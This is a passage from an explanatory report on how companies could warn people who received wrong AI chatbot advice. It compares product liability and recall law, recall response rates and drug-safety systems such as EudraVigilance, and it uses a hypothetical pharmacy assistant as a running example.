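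The victim would first have to win, which requires showing that somebody else read the story. In England he would also have to show serious harm to his reputation. If the company has deleted the chats, he may be unable to prove that anyone else saw the story.

### Who pays if nobody warned them?

Liability law doesn't tell a company to send a warning on a certain day, but it can make silence expensive.

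The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A pharmacy chain that puts its own name on a rented assistant may count as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped the Australian fireworks company that missed its deadline.

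The main doubt is whether wrong advice makes software defective, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product.

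A software supplier would cite that case. But an assistant sold to answer questions about medicines fails at its own job when it gives a dangerous answer, whereas a newspaper with one bad column still works as a newspaper. US courts have struggled with the same distinction. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, but only to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

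#### The duty to warn after a sale

Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, makes a seller liable for harm if a reasonable seller would have warned people after the sale. A reasonable seller would do so when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
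2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

If the assistant were a product, a case about the two medicines would easily meet the first and fourth conditions. The customers don't know that the answer was wrong, and they can stop taking the tablets. Identifying them is the difficult part. The pharmacy chain could reach 342 of its 2,000 recipients, so a court could readily find that it should have written to those 342. The chain could say it didn't know who the rest were, though a court might still expect a notice on its website.

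Some US states don't recognize a duty to warn after the sale. German courts have long required manufacturers to monitor how their products perform and to warn users of dangers discovered later. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the maker of unsafe nursing-care beds didn't also have to pay for refitting them. A German customer hurt by an assistant's answer could try to rely on the duty to warn, but would face the same argument about whether advice is a product.

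### Does deleting records protect a company?

Deleting records before anyone notices an error mostly lowers a company's legal exposure. A US seller can say that it couldn't identify the recipients. Article 19 of the GDPR excuses notices that are impossible to send. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence that it has, but not chats that it has already deleted on schedule. Even the order against DoNotPay covered only customers whose contact details the company still held. None of these rules requires a company to keep the information it would need to identify people it may later have to warn.

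Deleting records becomes legally riskier once the company knows about the error. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it lets them be lost in order to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company. Under the EU directive, a court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to produce. A manager who learns of the error on day 90 and lets the 30-day deletion continue therefore takes a much bigger risk than one who approved the schedule a year earlier.

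This gives companies a reason not to check their old answers, because a company that never checks never reaches the point where deleting records becomes risky. The *Restatement* partly addresses this by covering risks that a seller reasonably should have known about, but if the company never investigated, a claimant would have trouble proving what an investigation would have found.

The directive's preamble says that courts should presume a product is defective if it lacks the logging functions that the law requires. This will matter for high-risk systems once their logging duties begin, but not for ordinary advice chatbots.

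Records can also help a company defend itself. Moffatt beat Air Canada with a screenshot. If a customer produces a screenshot of part of a chat and the pharmacy has deleted its copy, the pharmacy can't show that the next message included advice to ask a pharmacist first. A claim can arrive long after a 30-day log has been deleted, since the directive generally allows claims for up to 10 years after the product went on the market, and up to 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Courts may also presume a defect when the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely, and a company without records would have little evidence to rebut that presumption.

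#### The cost of warning people

The strongest incentive against keeping records may be that a warning tells people they have a claim. Suppose the chain can reach 1,000 recipients, 20 of whom will be injured without a warning. If only one in ten injured customers would connect the injury to the chat and make a claim, the chain faces 2 claims. Now suppose it sends a warning that prevents half of the injuries. If 6 of the 10 customers who are still injured now know the cause and make a claim, the chain faces 6 claims, three times as many as without the warning.

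With these invented numbers and the same claim rates, the warning would save the chain money only if it prevented at least 17 of the 20 injuries. A warning within days might do that, but one after two months probably wouldn't. Early detection therefore improves the company's finances as well as its customers' safety.

A company has a much better reason to warn people if it expects its internal messages to come out in court. If a claimant's lawyer finds an email showing that managers knew about the error and decided not to write to customers, a US jury may be able to add punitive damages, and the number of claims will rise anyway once the silence becomes public.

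The law could reduce the legal risk of telling people that they received a wrong answer. US federal courts generally don't let claimants use a safety measure that a company took after an injury as proof that the product was defective, though they disagree about whether this covers recall letters. The EU directive makes courts consider a recall when they judge whether a product was defective, although according to its preamble a recall alone doesn't create a presumption that it was. A European company that writes to its customers therefore has to expect a court to consider the letter if one of them sues.

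## How do product recalls reach buyers, and how many respond?

In the EU, a company that recalls a dangerous product must contact every affected buyer it can identify and publish a notice for the others. Many buyers ignore both. In US recalls where the company could contact nearly all of its customers, owners accepted a repair, replacement or refund for about half of the products, compared with about 6% in recalls announced by press release. An advice recall could borrow a lot from this system, but it would lack the advantage that a faulty product is usually still in the buyer's house.

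### Companies must use the customer data they have

The main rule is Article 35 of the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023). It covers recalls and "safety warnings", meaning information consumers need to use a product safely. Because the regulation defines a recall as an attempt to get the product back, an advice recall is more like a safety warning. In both cases, the company must directly notify all the affected consumers it can identify, without undue delay. If it collects its customers' personal data, it must use that data to notify them.

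Suppose the pharmacy chain learns that the seams of a hot-water bottle it sells can split. If its loyalty card records what each customer buys, the chain has to look up who bought the bottle and write to them.

Some customers refuse loyalty cards because they expect marketing emails. A company whose registration or loyalty scheme shows who bought what must therefore let customers leave separate contact details, which it may use only for recalls and safety warnings. It may collect only the minimum details needed.

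When a company can't reach everyone directly, it must also publish a clear notice as widely as possible, through its website, social media, newsletters and shops, and the mass media where appropriate. Article 36 requires a written recall notice to include the headline "Product safety recall", a picture of the product, its batch or serial number, the danger, what to do, the remedies on offer and a free phone number or online service. The company must avoid words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary", "precautionary" or "in rare situations".

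According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), companies' duty to use customer data "already at their disposal" is "fully compatible" with EU data protection law, and companies should mention the duty in their privacy statements. The firm that holds the customer data should normally contact buyers, so the maker of the hot-water bottle would ask the pharmacy chain to write the letters. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that followed them would be in a strong position if a customer complained.

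Companies have to contact buyers directly only if they already have the data to do so. For six years, they must be able to tell the authorities which businesses supplied a product to them and which businesses they supplied, but they don't have to know which consumers bought it. If the chain deleted its purchase records after 30 days, it would only have to issue a public notice for most buyers of the hot-water bottle. The Commission may require companies to let customers register particular types of product, though customers could still decline. The rule avoids conflicting with data minimisation partly because it requires so little of companies.

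The guidelines also name chatbots among the products the regulation covers, which makes that reading more likely than the word "item" alone suggests. Only the Court of Justice can settle it. If that reading is right, the chain would have a legal duty on day 90 to use whatever chat records it still had. However, the Commission's short answer on privacy doesn't mention health data, which needs a second legal ground.

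### What the response rates measure

At a workshop in July 2017, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of household goods, presented an analysis of 865 closed cases from the fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Companies had corrected (taken back, repaired or replaced) 65% of the recalled products. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the period as 2014 to 2016, but the presentation discussed a recall from 2013.

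The 65% includes unsold stock in warehouses and shops, which is easy to pull. Among products already in consumers' hands, the rate was around 6%, according to the transcript in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017). *Measuring and maximising the impact of product recalls globally* (Gupta, 2018), a summary of an OECD workshop, calls the 65% a "high average return rate". A reader could easily think this means two in three buyers responded.

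Even the 6% is uncertain, and it could be too high or too low. Kids In Danger, a US child safety group, points out in *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017) that cases with poor returns tend to stay open longer and so drop out of a sample of closed cases. But nobody counts the owners who hear about a recall and throw the product away, so although they are safe, they look the same in the figures as people who never heard.

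Consumer response rates also differed by price, at about 4% for products costing under $20 and about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. One recall of some 1.6 million products lowered the average for the $1,000 to $4,999 range from about 33% to 15%. The averages therefore seem to count every product equally, so a single large recall can outweigh many small ones.

CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) covers 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, with more than 13 million units sold and an average price of $188. Companies attempted only about 467,000 direct notices, fewer than four for every 100 products, probably because they didn't know who most of the buyers were.

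Many of the 13 million products were no longer in use, because children grow out of them. The staff assumed that each child uses a crib for 24 months and a stroller for 36, and put second-hand use at 37% of cribs and 27% of strollers. That left an estimated 6.3 million products in use. On average, the number of people who contacted the company equalled about 25% of the products in use. Companies corrected 15% of the products sold, or 20% of those in use.

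The 25% is the average of the individual recalls' rates, so a small recall counts as much as a large one. Dividing all 1.2 million inquiries by the 6.3 million products gives 19%, though some people may have inquired more than once. Both figures are valid, so a company could report whichever looks better.

European survey data suggest that many people who see a recall notice still take a risk. The full report of the European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) includes answers from 1,147 people about a recall of something they owned. Half contacted the company, 13% threw the product away, 24% kept using it with extra caution, and 13% did nothing. These answers are self-reported, so the actual response is probably worse. The people who did nothing mostly gave practical reasons, such as the product being cheap (25%) or the process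 taking too much time or effort (21%).

### Where "50% against 6%" comes from

People who work on recalls often say that direct notice gets a 50% response and press releases get 6%. Sedgwick, a company that helps others run recalls, attributes this comparison to a CPSC study in its blog post *Improving response rates with direct notifications*. The figures come from the "Recall Data" slides that Carol Cave, a CPSC official, presented at the 2017 workshop, and are based on the same 865 cases.

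The CPSC normally announces a recall in a press release. It issues a "recall alert" instead if the company can show that it can contact all, or virtually all, buyers directly. In Cave's comparison, the consumer correction rate was about 50% for recall alerts and 6% for press releases.

The products probably differed as well as the messages. Companies that know nearly every buyer tend to sell online or by phone, or to sell things that need an account. The sample included two recalls of personal emergency alarms, each with about 200,000 units in use. Their correction rates were very high, which Cave attributed to the companies' having customers' contact details and to the seriousness of an alarm that might not work. The owner of a $15 toaster might well have ignored an equally direct email. Nothing in Cave's talk suggests that the analysts adjusted for the products' price, age or danger.

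The 6% for press releases also includes some owners who got a letter or email, because the CPSC typically asks companies to contact the customers they know about in every recall. The average for all consumer products was also around 6%, so recall alerts can have covered only a few percent of the products. The 50% therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the market.

The comparison suggests that even when a company can reach almost everyone, about half of the products still go uncorrected. It can't show that adding emails to an ordinary recall would raise its response from 6% to 50%.

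The European Commission's study is better evidence that the message itself makes a difference. In an online experiment, 10,013 people in ten countries answered questions about products they "owned" in the exercise. Meanwhile, some saw a banner advertisement about a recall and others got an email-style notification. They could ignore it or read more, and then return, throw away or keep the product. People were considerably more likely to look at and act on the email-style notification than the banner. But nobody had a dangerous product at home, and returning a product in the experiment took less effort than mailing back a real one.

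The summary of the European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to maximise the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) estimates that injuries from recalled products still in people's hands cost the EU €378 million in 2019, and that direct contact instead of general advertising could have saved €73 million. Both figures depend on the chance that an unreturned product injures someone, which the study puts between 0.01% and 1%. If that chance is the same for every product, direct contact would avoid about a fifth of the cost, whatever the chance is.

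In other cases where a company could reach nearly every owner, the response was higher still:

| Recall | How the company could reach owners | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy Note7 phones, 4.6 million | Alerts to customers and to the phones themselves | 97% within seven months |
| US cars, an older overall figure | Vehicle registration | About 72% |
| A US home-shopping retailer, reported in 2003 | Customers' contact details | 60% |

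Samsung had advantages that few other companies have. Its phones could catch fire, and passengers couldn't take them on planes. Gupta reports that the company sent more than 23 million alerts and push notifications, then issued a software update that cut the battery's capacity to zero. Cars are a better guide to ordinary recalls. They are expensive and dangerous, and their owners are on a register, yet more than a quarter of recalled cars went unrepaired, according to an older CPSC meeting summary.

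### Getting people to register

Most makers of household goods have no list of their buyers, so they ask buyers to register. The best-known test of making this easier began in 1993, when a US federal standard started requiring manufacturers to include a postage-paid registration form with each new child car seat. Owners registered about 3% of seats before the rule and an average of 27% from 1996 to 2000. The repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, according to estimates by the US road safety agency quoted in the CPSC's 2012 report.

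These figures allow a rough estimate of how much registration helps. Let *r* be the repair rate among registered owners and *u* the rate among the rest, and suppose that neither changed over the period:

- Before: 0.03*r* + 0.97*u* = 13.8%
- After: 0.27*r* + 0.73*u* = 21.5%

Solving the two equations gives about 45% for registered owners and 13% for the others. The 45% is close to the 50% for recall alerts, which is reassuring because the figures come from different products and decades. But the estimates come from comparing two periods, not from a trial. Parents may have become more careful about car seats for other reasons, and those who post a card may be people who would have heard about a recall anyway.

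Even with prepaid cards, buyers left 73% of seats unregistered. The CPSC's report attributes low registration partly to the low price of many products and partly to buyers' fear that companies will pass on their personal details for marketing. In one of its focus groups, participants preferred email to any other way of hearing about a recall, but some wouldn't give their email address because of spam.

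The newest field evidence comes from the UK. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) had found that only 53% of consumers had registered a recent purchase of a large appliance. It also reported that 83% of people who registered a product did so mainly to get or extend a warranty. OPSS then worked with the manufacturers Whirlpool and Beko to test a message from the regulator telling buyers that registering was vital "in case of essential product safety updates".

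OPSS's *Trials to increase rates of consumer product registration* (2023), which the government released only in March 2025, tested whether a safety message leads more buyers to register their appliances. In the Whirlpool trial, with 16,233 appliances, online registration rose by 2 percentage points when the message came in a leaflet and by 4 when it was part of the registration material. Using both had no effect, which is hard to explain. In the Beko trial, with 59,081 appliances, using both raised registration by 6 points. At face value, a safety message raises registration slightly, but OPSS warns that practical difficulties weakened the trials.

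Manufacturers had been reluctant to mention safety because buyers might think their machines were less safe than a competitor's. An AI company might be reluctant for the same reason to ask users for a phone number so it could warn them if an answer turned out to be dangerous.

Burdon and Gupta's *Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness* (2020), written for the OECD, advises companies to use registration data by default only for problems with the product, not for marketing. The EU rule on safety-only contact details follows the same idea. People may plausibly give a company more data if the law limits how the company can use it, but the British trials can't confirm this because they tested a safety message, not a promise of no marketing.

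### What an advice recall can borrow

The batch number is the most useful part of a product recall to copy. EU law requires products to carry a type, batch or serial number that consumers can easily see. A poster about the hot-water bottle can give the number, and a customer can check her own bottle and get a definite answer without the chain learning that she looked. This also works for people the manufacturer has no record of, such as someone who bought a crib second-hand.

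A batch number also helps a company notify buyers directly, but only if the company has linked the number to a buyer. British retailers told OPSS that they know who bought a washing machine but usually not its serial number, so they can't tell which customers have one from a faulty production run. The pharmacy chain has the same problem if it knows who used its assistant but not what the assistant told them.

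Safety-only contact details would suit a chat assistant just as well as a washing machine.

Public notices can also be used to recall AI advice, and product recalls offer some evidence that they may be worthwhile. Fifteen of the companies in the crib and stroller study reported no direct notices, yet together they received more than 450,000 inquiries. Manufacturers told the CPSC that mass publicity works mostly soon after the announcement, while a website is better for people who come across the problem later.

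As a rough illustration, suppose the pharmacy chain got the American response rates. It can directly reach 342 of its 2,000 recipients, and if half of them responded, that would be 171 people. If 6% of the other 1,658 responded to a public notice, that would add about 99, for a total of 270, or 14%. If the chain had kept every conversation and could directly reach 1,026 people, the same rates would give about 571 responses, or 29%. Keeping the records would roughly double the number of people who respond, but the chain would still see no response from most recipients.

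### What doesn't carry over

Nobody can return advice, so there is nothing to repair, replace or refund in the way that Article 37 of the regulation requires for products. Responding is therefore easier for the pharmacy customer, who doesn't have to pack a parcel or wait for a repair kit. Effort was one of the main reasons people gave for ignoring a recall. She also has more at stake than the owner of a cheap toaster. The rates above may therefore underestimate the response to a warning about medicines. But they may instead overestimate it, since she gets no money for responding and might not believe that the assistant was wrong.

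It also makes success harder to measure. A manufacturer can count the cribs it has repaired, but a count of calls to the chain's pharmacists would miss customers who read the email and stop taking one of the tablets without calling. Burdon and Gupta suggest several measures for products besides returns, including injuries after the announcement. Counting injuries would suit advice better than counting replies, although the chain would rarely hear about them.

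Advice recalls also often need to reach people sooner than product recalls do. A faulty crib stays dangerous for as long as a child sleeps in it, so a letter sent a year later can still save a life, and EU law sets no time limit on claiming a remedy in a recall. Some advice also stays dangerous, because a customer may take the two medicines together for years. Other advice does its harm the first time someone acts on it, as the Australian fireworks company found. Samsung took four months to get 90% of its phones back, which was an excellent result for phones, but an advice recall that slow would often be useless.

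The standard wording would need changing too. An EU recall notice has to tell consumers to stop using the product immediately, which is sensible for a hot-water bottle but could be dangerous for a heart medicine. The chain would also struggle to avoid the softening language that Article 36 discourages, because its staff may not know exactly who got the wrong answer.

Manufacturers mostly avoid this problem by recalling the whole batch, including the many products that work. The owner of a working phone loses some time but gets a refund. If the chain wrote to everyone who asked about the two medicines, it would worry the people who got correct answers and give them nothing in return.

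The hardest difference to overcome between recalling a product and recalling advice is that advice leaves no object in the house. A parent who sees a crib recall on television can check the label on the crib. A customer who sees a poster about the pharmacy's AI assistant has to remember whether she asked about those two medicines two months ago, and what it replied. If the chat has gone from her account and she took no screenshot, she has no record to check. Her father, who takes the tablets, never saw the chat, so he can't even try to remember it.

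## How are drug risks handled without a list of everyone who took the drug?

Drug makers mostly don't know who takes their medicines. When a drug is found to have a new danger, the warning goes to doctors and pharmacists, who can look up which of their patients take it. This is a good model for AI tools that professionals use, but it fits chatbots used at home much less well, because no professional is there to find and warn the people affected. Even with drugs, letters to professionals work less reliably than one would hope.

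### From a fainting patient to a warning

Regulators approve most medicines after trials on a few thousand people. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a one in four chance of including even one case. Much of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, consists of finding the side effects that trials miss.

Suppose a woman in Cork faints a week after starting a new blood-pressure tablet, and her GP suspects the tablet. The GP can report this to the maker or to the Irish medicines regulator, and so can the patient. Either way the report ends up in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, according to EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026), a set of training slides. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency, which runs the database.)

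The recipient of a report first checks that it contains the minimum information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) requires at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and the medicine concerned. "Identifiable" has a looser meaning here than in privacy law. The details only need to confirm that a real patient exists, so "a woman, 61" is enough. The medicine's maker then has 15 days to send a serious case to EudraVigilance and 90 days to send any other.

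One fainting patient proves little, because people faint for many reasons. Analysts look for a signal, which EMA (2026) defines as information suggesting a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and a harm, or a new side to a known link, that warrants further investigation. They can't work out from the database how often the tablet makes people faint, because it has no entries for the people who took it without trouble. So they compare reports with other reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

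**(a / b) ÷ (c / d)**

Here *a* is the number of reports of fainting on this tablet, *b* is the number of reports of anything else on this tablet, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other medicines. If 40 of the tablet's 1,000 reports mention fainting, compared with 10,000 of the 1,000,000 reports on other medicines, the ratio is (40 / 960) ÷ (10,000 / 990,000), or about 4.1.

That is high enough to investigate, but it doesn't mean the tablet makes fainting four times as likely. Most reactions never get reported, and a newspaper story about the tablet can prompt a rush of reports.

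If a regulator thinks a safety signal needs further analysis, the authorities have up to 30 days to confirm the signal. EMA's safety committee can then recommend a new warning in the leaflet, a restriction on who may take the drug, or its withdrawal. For urgent risks, the regulator can make the company write to health professionals. In Ireland these letters usually come by post, according to *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners* (Ryan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026).

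Regulators may have to warn doctors more than once. The EU restricted fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, in 2019 because they can damage tendons, muscles and nerves. An EMA-funded study suggested that doctors may have kept prescribing them outside the permitted uses until 2021, so a second letter went out in June 2023.

### Who knows which patients took the drug

The maker of the blood-pressure tablet sells it to wholesalers, who sell it to pharmacies. Since 2019, prescription packs in most EU countries have carried an individual serial number, which the pharmacist checks against a database to catch fakes. That database shows that a pharmacy dispensed the pack, but not to whom. The GP's notes and the pharmacy's dispensing records identify the patient, and the GP and pharmacy need those records for the patient's care anyway.

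A letter about the tablet therefore requires no new personal data. Each GP can search her own patients' records for it and judge what each patient should do, which matters because stopping a drug can also be dangerous. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can seriously harm a baby in the womb, but a woman who reads this in the news and suddenly stops taking it could have a severe seizure.

Some drugs are risky enough that the maker does keep a list. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, can dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count, and in the UK the companies that sell it have run blood-monitoring services that register each patient. So regulators can require a list for a particular drug when the danger justifies it.

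### How EudraVigilance settled its clash with privacy

EudraVigilance doesn't need to contact patients, but it holds a great deal of information about their health. In 2023 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, audited it. Postigo (2024) reports in *EudraVigilance* that the main recommendation was a common policy on masking personal data, which everyone who sends in reports would have to follow. Caetano acknowledges in *Updates on EudraVigilance* that the member states had never agreed on such a policy, although the GDPR had applied since 2018.

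EMA judged that 209 of the 282 fields in the standard electronic report could help identify someone, alone or in combination. These included names, but also the patient's country, age, sex, medical history, reaction and drugs. EMA then checked whether each field was needed to detect signals, spot duplicate reports or process cases. Fields that served none of these purposes had to be removed.

The result came out in July 2025 as Addendum II to Module VI of the EU's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practice, which apply to both drug companies and regulators. The addendum sorts the fields into three groups. The examples below come from Oracle's *EMA(R3) masking rule updates*, a note for users of the company's drug safety software, and from Postigo's slides.

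| Treatment | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 11 | Name, address, phone and fax number of the person sending the report for a company or regulator |
| Masked | 13 | Reporter's name, organisation, street and phone number; the patient's GP, specialist and hospital record numbers |
| Kept | The rest | Patient's initials, date of birth, sex and medical history; reporter's city; the drug and the reaction |

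A masked field carries a marker showing that the sender has the information but is withholding it. The 11 blank fields have no marker only because the file format doesn't allow one there. If a sender forgets to mask a field or leave it blank, the system masks or deletes the data automatically, and EMA committed to cleaning up old reports in the same way.

The masking removes the Cork patient's record numbers and her GP's name, which makes it much harder for anyone with only the central database to find her. But the maker or the Irish regulator, whichever took the report, can still ask the GP follow-up questions.

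The list protects patients less than one might expect, because 20 of the 24 fields that senders must blank or mask concern the reporter or the sender. The other four concern the patient or, where a report is about a child, the parent. If EMA's count of 209 still holds, senders need not blank or mask about 185 fields that could help identify someone. A neighbour who saw the woman's initials, date of birth, illness and GP's city could probably recognise her.

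A patient and her GP may both report the same fainting fit, and without initials and a birth date the database might count it twice. Duplicates would push up *a* in the formula and could create a false signal. The 2024 consultation draft had 14 masked and 12 blank fields, and the final version dropped one from each group: the patient's investigation number and the sender's email address.

Organisations evidently differ on which personal data are "necessary". Swissmedic's *Masking of personal data in individual case safety reports* (2026) adopted the EU rules for Switzerland from 1 August 2026, citing an overriding public interest. But Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Data masked in exports* describes a reporting system, VigiFlow, that masks patients' initials and the date and cause of death when it shares reports for analysis. The centre also has to deal with duplicate reports, because it runs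 the World Health Organization's global database of side effects.

Access to the reports in EudraVigilance is also restricted. Regulators can see everything, drug companies see what they need for their safety duties, and the public sees a small subset. EU law obliges the companies and regulators to process these reports, so unlike the pharmacy chain, they don't have to ask for the patient's consent or argue that their interest in safety outweighs her interests.

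### Reports that outlive the drug

Makers must keep safety data on a medicine for as long as it is authorised and for at least 10 years afterwards, under Article 12 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012*. Other laws can extend this period. Regulation 2025/1466 amended many parts of the 2012 regulation but did not change Article 12.

If the blood-pressure tablet stays on the market for 25 years, the maker must keep a report from its first year for about 35 years. The pharmacy chain may keep chatbot conversations for 30 days, but its log covers everyone who asked a question, while the maker's reports cover only the small minority of patients who had a suspected reaction. An AI company that copied the drug rule would keep complaints about wrong answers for as long as the system was in use, and could still delete ordinary conversations early.

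The retention period also depends on the product, not on the age of the record. This suits safety evidence, because a second report in year 20 may help explain one from year two. A fixed period such as six months would mean deleting the first report long before then.

### When the batch matters

Tablets made by a chemical process vary little from one batch to the next. Vaccines, antibodies and other biological medicines come from living cells or organisms, and a small change in production can alter a batch. Under EU law, reports on these medicines should therefore include the brand name and batch number. According to the product information, doctors and nurses should record both when they give the medicine.

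In March 2021, Austria suspended one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, ABV5300, after a vaccinated person died from blood clots. The batch held a million doses and had gone to 17 EU countries, and the other 16 could use the batch number to identify which doses to check. The number also helped investigators test whether the problem was limited to particular batches. EMA later found no evidence that it was, and concluded in April that the vaccine itself could very rarely cause unusual clots.

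In the same way, an AI company could use a record of the documents and model version behind each answer to tell whether a fault is limited to one leaflet or affects the whole system.

#### Blood donors and recipients

The rules are strictest for blood. A 2002 EU directive requires blood services and hospitals to be able to trace every donation from donor to recipient and back, and to keep the data needed to do so for at least 30 years. A regulation adopted in 2024 will replace the directive in August 2027 and keep the 30-year minimum.

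Each donation gets a unique number. The blood service knows which donor gave it and which hospital received it, and the hospital knows which patient it went into. Neither needs the names the other holds. If a donor tests positive for an infection, the blood service gives the numbers of her earlier donations to the hospitals that received them, which find and contact the patients. This is called a look-back. Tracing also works the other way, from a patient who falls ill to the donor, then to other patients who got the donor's blood.

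This is almost the same as the arrangement between the pharmacy chain and its software supplier, except that the law requires both halves of the blood record to be kept for the same length of time.

Before the directive existed, the UK began screening blood donations for hepatitis C in September 1991, but it didn't start tracing people who had received blood from infected donors until 1995. Hospitals couldn't find many of them, partly because old records had gone missing or staff had destroyed them. Hepatitis C can damage the liver for decades without symptoms, so patients who were never told they might be infected had little reason to get tested.

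| Product | What links it to a person | Who holds the link | How long they must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tablets | Prescription and dispensing records | GP and pharmacy | Depends on the country |
| Biological medicines | Patient record with a batch number | Hospital, GP or pharmacy | Depends on the country |
| Blood | Donation number | Blood service and hospital | At least 30 years |
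| Pharmacy chatbot's answer | Session code | Software company and pharmacy chain | Usually no minimum |

Thirty years is a long time to keep health data, but a blood record contains very little. It shows that a patient received a certain unit on a certain day, and it can omit the reason. Keeping chatbot answers for 30 years would be hard to defend, because most of them do their harm quickly or not at all. But the blood rules show that lawmakers will accept a very long retention period when the danger is serious and slow to appear and the record contains little beyond the link between patient and unit.

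### How well do the letters work?

de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, reviewed 60 publications on 31 safety letters that European regulators had issued since 2008. The studies measured things like whether doctors knew about the risk, whether they prescribed differently and whether patients had fewer bad reactions. Combining related results gave 103 outcomes. The reviewers rated an outcome "high" if at least three-quarters of the analyses behind it found a significant effect in the intended direction, and "low" if fewer than a quarter did.

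Only 30 of the letters' 103 outcomes rated high. Another 28 were intermediate, 24 were low, and the studies didn't allow a verdict on the other 21. Excluding those 21, just over a third rated high. Letters about deadly risks did no better than the others.

The scoring doesn't measure the size of an effect. A tiny change can be statistically significant if the study is large enough, while a big change can go undetected in a small study. Some letters also arrived after doctors had heard the news and changed what they prescribed, which looks like failure in the statistics even though patients were safer.

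The review also left out letters about recalls and withdrawals, the closest parallel to recalling AI advice. An earlier review of British warnings, summarised by Ryan and colleagues, did include withdrawals. Prescribing fell by 78% on average after letters announcing withdrawals, but by 34% after letters that restricted a drug's use or changed its approved uses. Withdrawn drugs are easy to stop prescribing because pharmacies can no longer get them. The AI equivalent would be switching off the assistant, which would prevent new wrong answers but not correct those already given.

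#### Do doctors pass the warning on?

Changing future prescriptions doesn't warn a patient who already has the tablets at home. In 2024 Ryan and colleagues surveyed 277 GPs and 219 community pharmacists in Ireland about what they did when a letter contained recommendations. A third of the pharmacists and 12% of the GPs said they contacted the patients concerned. To raise the matter at the next repeat prescription, 34% of the pharmacists and 12% of the GPs said they put an alert on the patient's record.

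These figures probably make the response look better than it was. Only about 6% of the people invited took part, and those who answer a survey about safety letters are likely to care about them more than most. But some GPs said they hadn't called anyone because they had already made the change, or because the drug was for short-term use and the patient had finished it.

As a rough comparison, suppose 2,000 patients take a drug and a third of them go to pharmacists who would contact them. The drug's maker would then reach about 667 people without holding any patient's name, nearly twice the 342 that the pharmacy chain could reach with its 30-day logs. This again overestimates the letters' reach, since it assumes that each pharmacist can find every affected patient and that every call gets through.

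GPs most often blamed a lack of time. When asked what would help, 93% of them and 90% of the pharmacists wanted an alert in the patient's electronic record when they are about to prescribe. That is probably the best idea to borrow for AI. The assistant could show a warning the next time the customer opens it, which doesn't depend on anyone having spare time but only reaches customers who come back.

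*Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication* points out that there is no standardised, regular check on whether the letters work, so nobody knows whether they are improving.

### Which AI services have someone in the doctor's position?

| AI service | Is there a professional in between? | Who could find the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads scans | Yes, a radiologist | The hospital, from patient records |
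| Assistant for an insurer's claims staff | Yes, the claims officer | The insurer, from claim files |
| Pharmacy chain's customer chat | Not in the chat, but the chain employs pharmacists | The chain, while both halves of the record last |
| City information chatbot without sign-in | No | Usually nobody |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at home | No | The AI company, if the user signed in and the chat still exists |

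In the first two rows, the company that makes the software can act like a drug maker by telling its business customers what went wrong, so that they can look up their own patients or clients. The QRISK2 review worked this way because the wrong scores were still in patients' records. But if a doctor asks a chatbot on her own phone and writes down only her conclusion, the hospital can't tell which patients the chatbot affected. Recording that a tool was involved, and which version, would make AI advice traceable, as a batch number does for a vaccine.

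In the last row, the only person to write to is the user. A drug maker can manage without a patient list because GPs and pharmacies have one. If OpenAI deletes its record of a home user's conversation, no intermediary like a GP or pharmacy has a copy. This is the main weakness of the analogy, and it affects the services people use most.

The pharmacy chain's pharmacists could search its dispensing records for customers who had recently collected both medicines, without using the chat logs. Everyone on that list is in danger if they take the two together, whatever the assistant told them. The search would also find the father in the earlier example, who takes the tablets but never used the chat. It would miss customers who got one of the medicines elsewhere or bought it over the counter without a loyalty card.

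The chain would warn people based on the drugs they take rather than the advice they read, which is how drug safety has always worked. Air Canada could have used its fare records in the same way. This only works if the organisation's other records show who is at risk. General chatbot companies rarely have such records, and it would be alarming if they did.

### Who would collect reports of bad advice?

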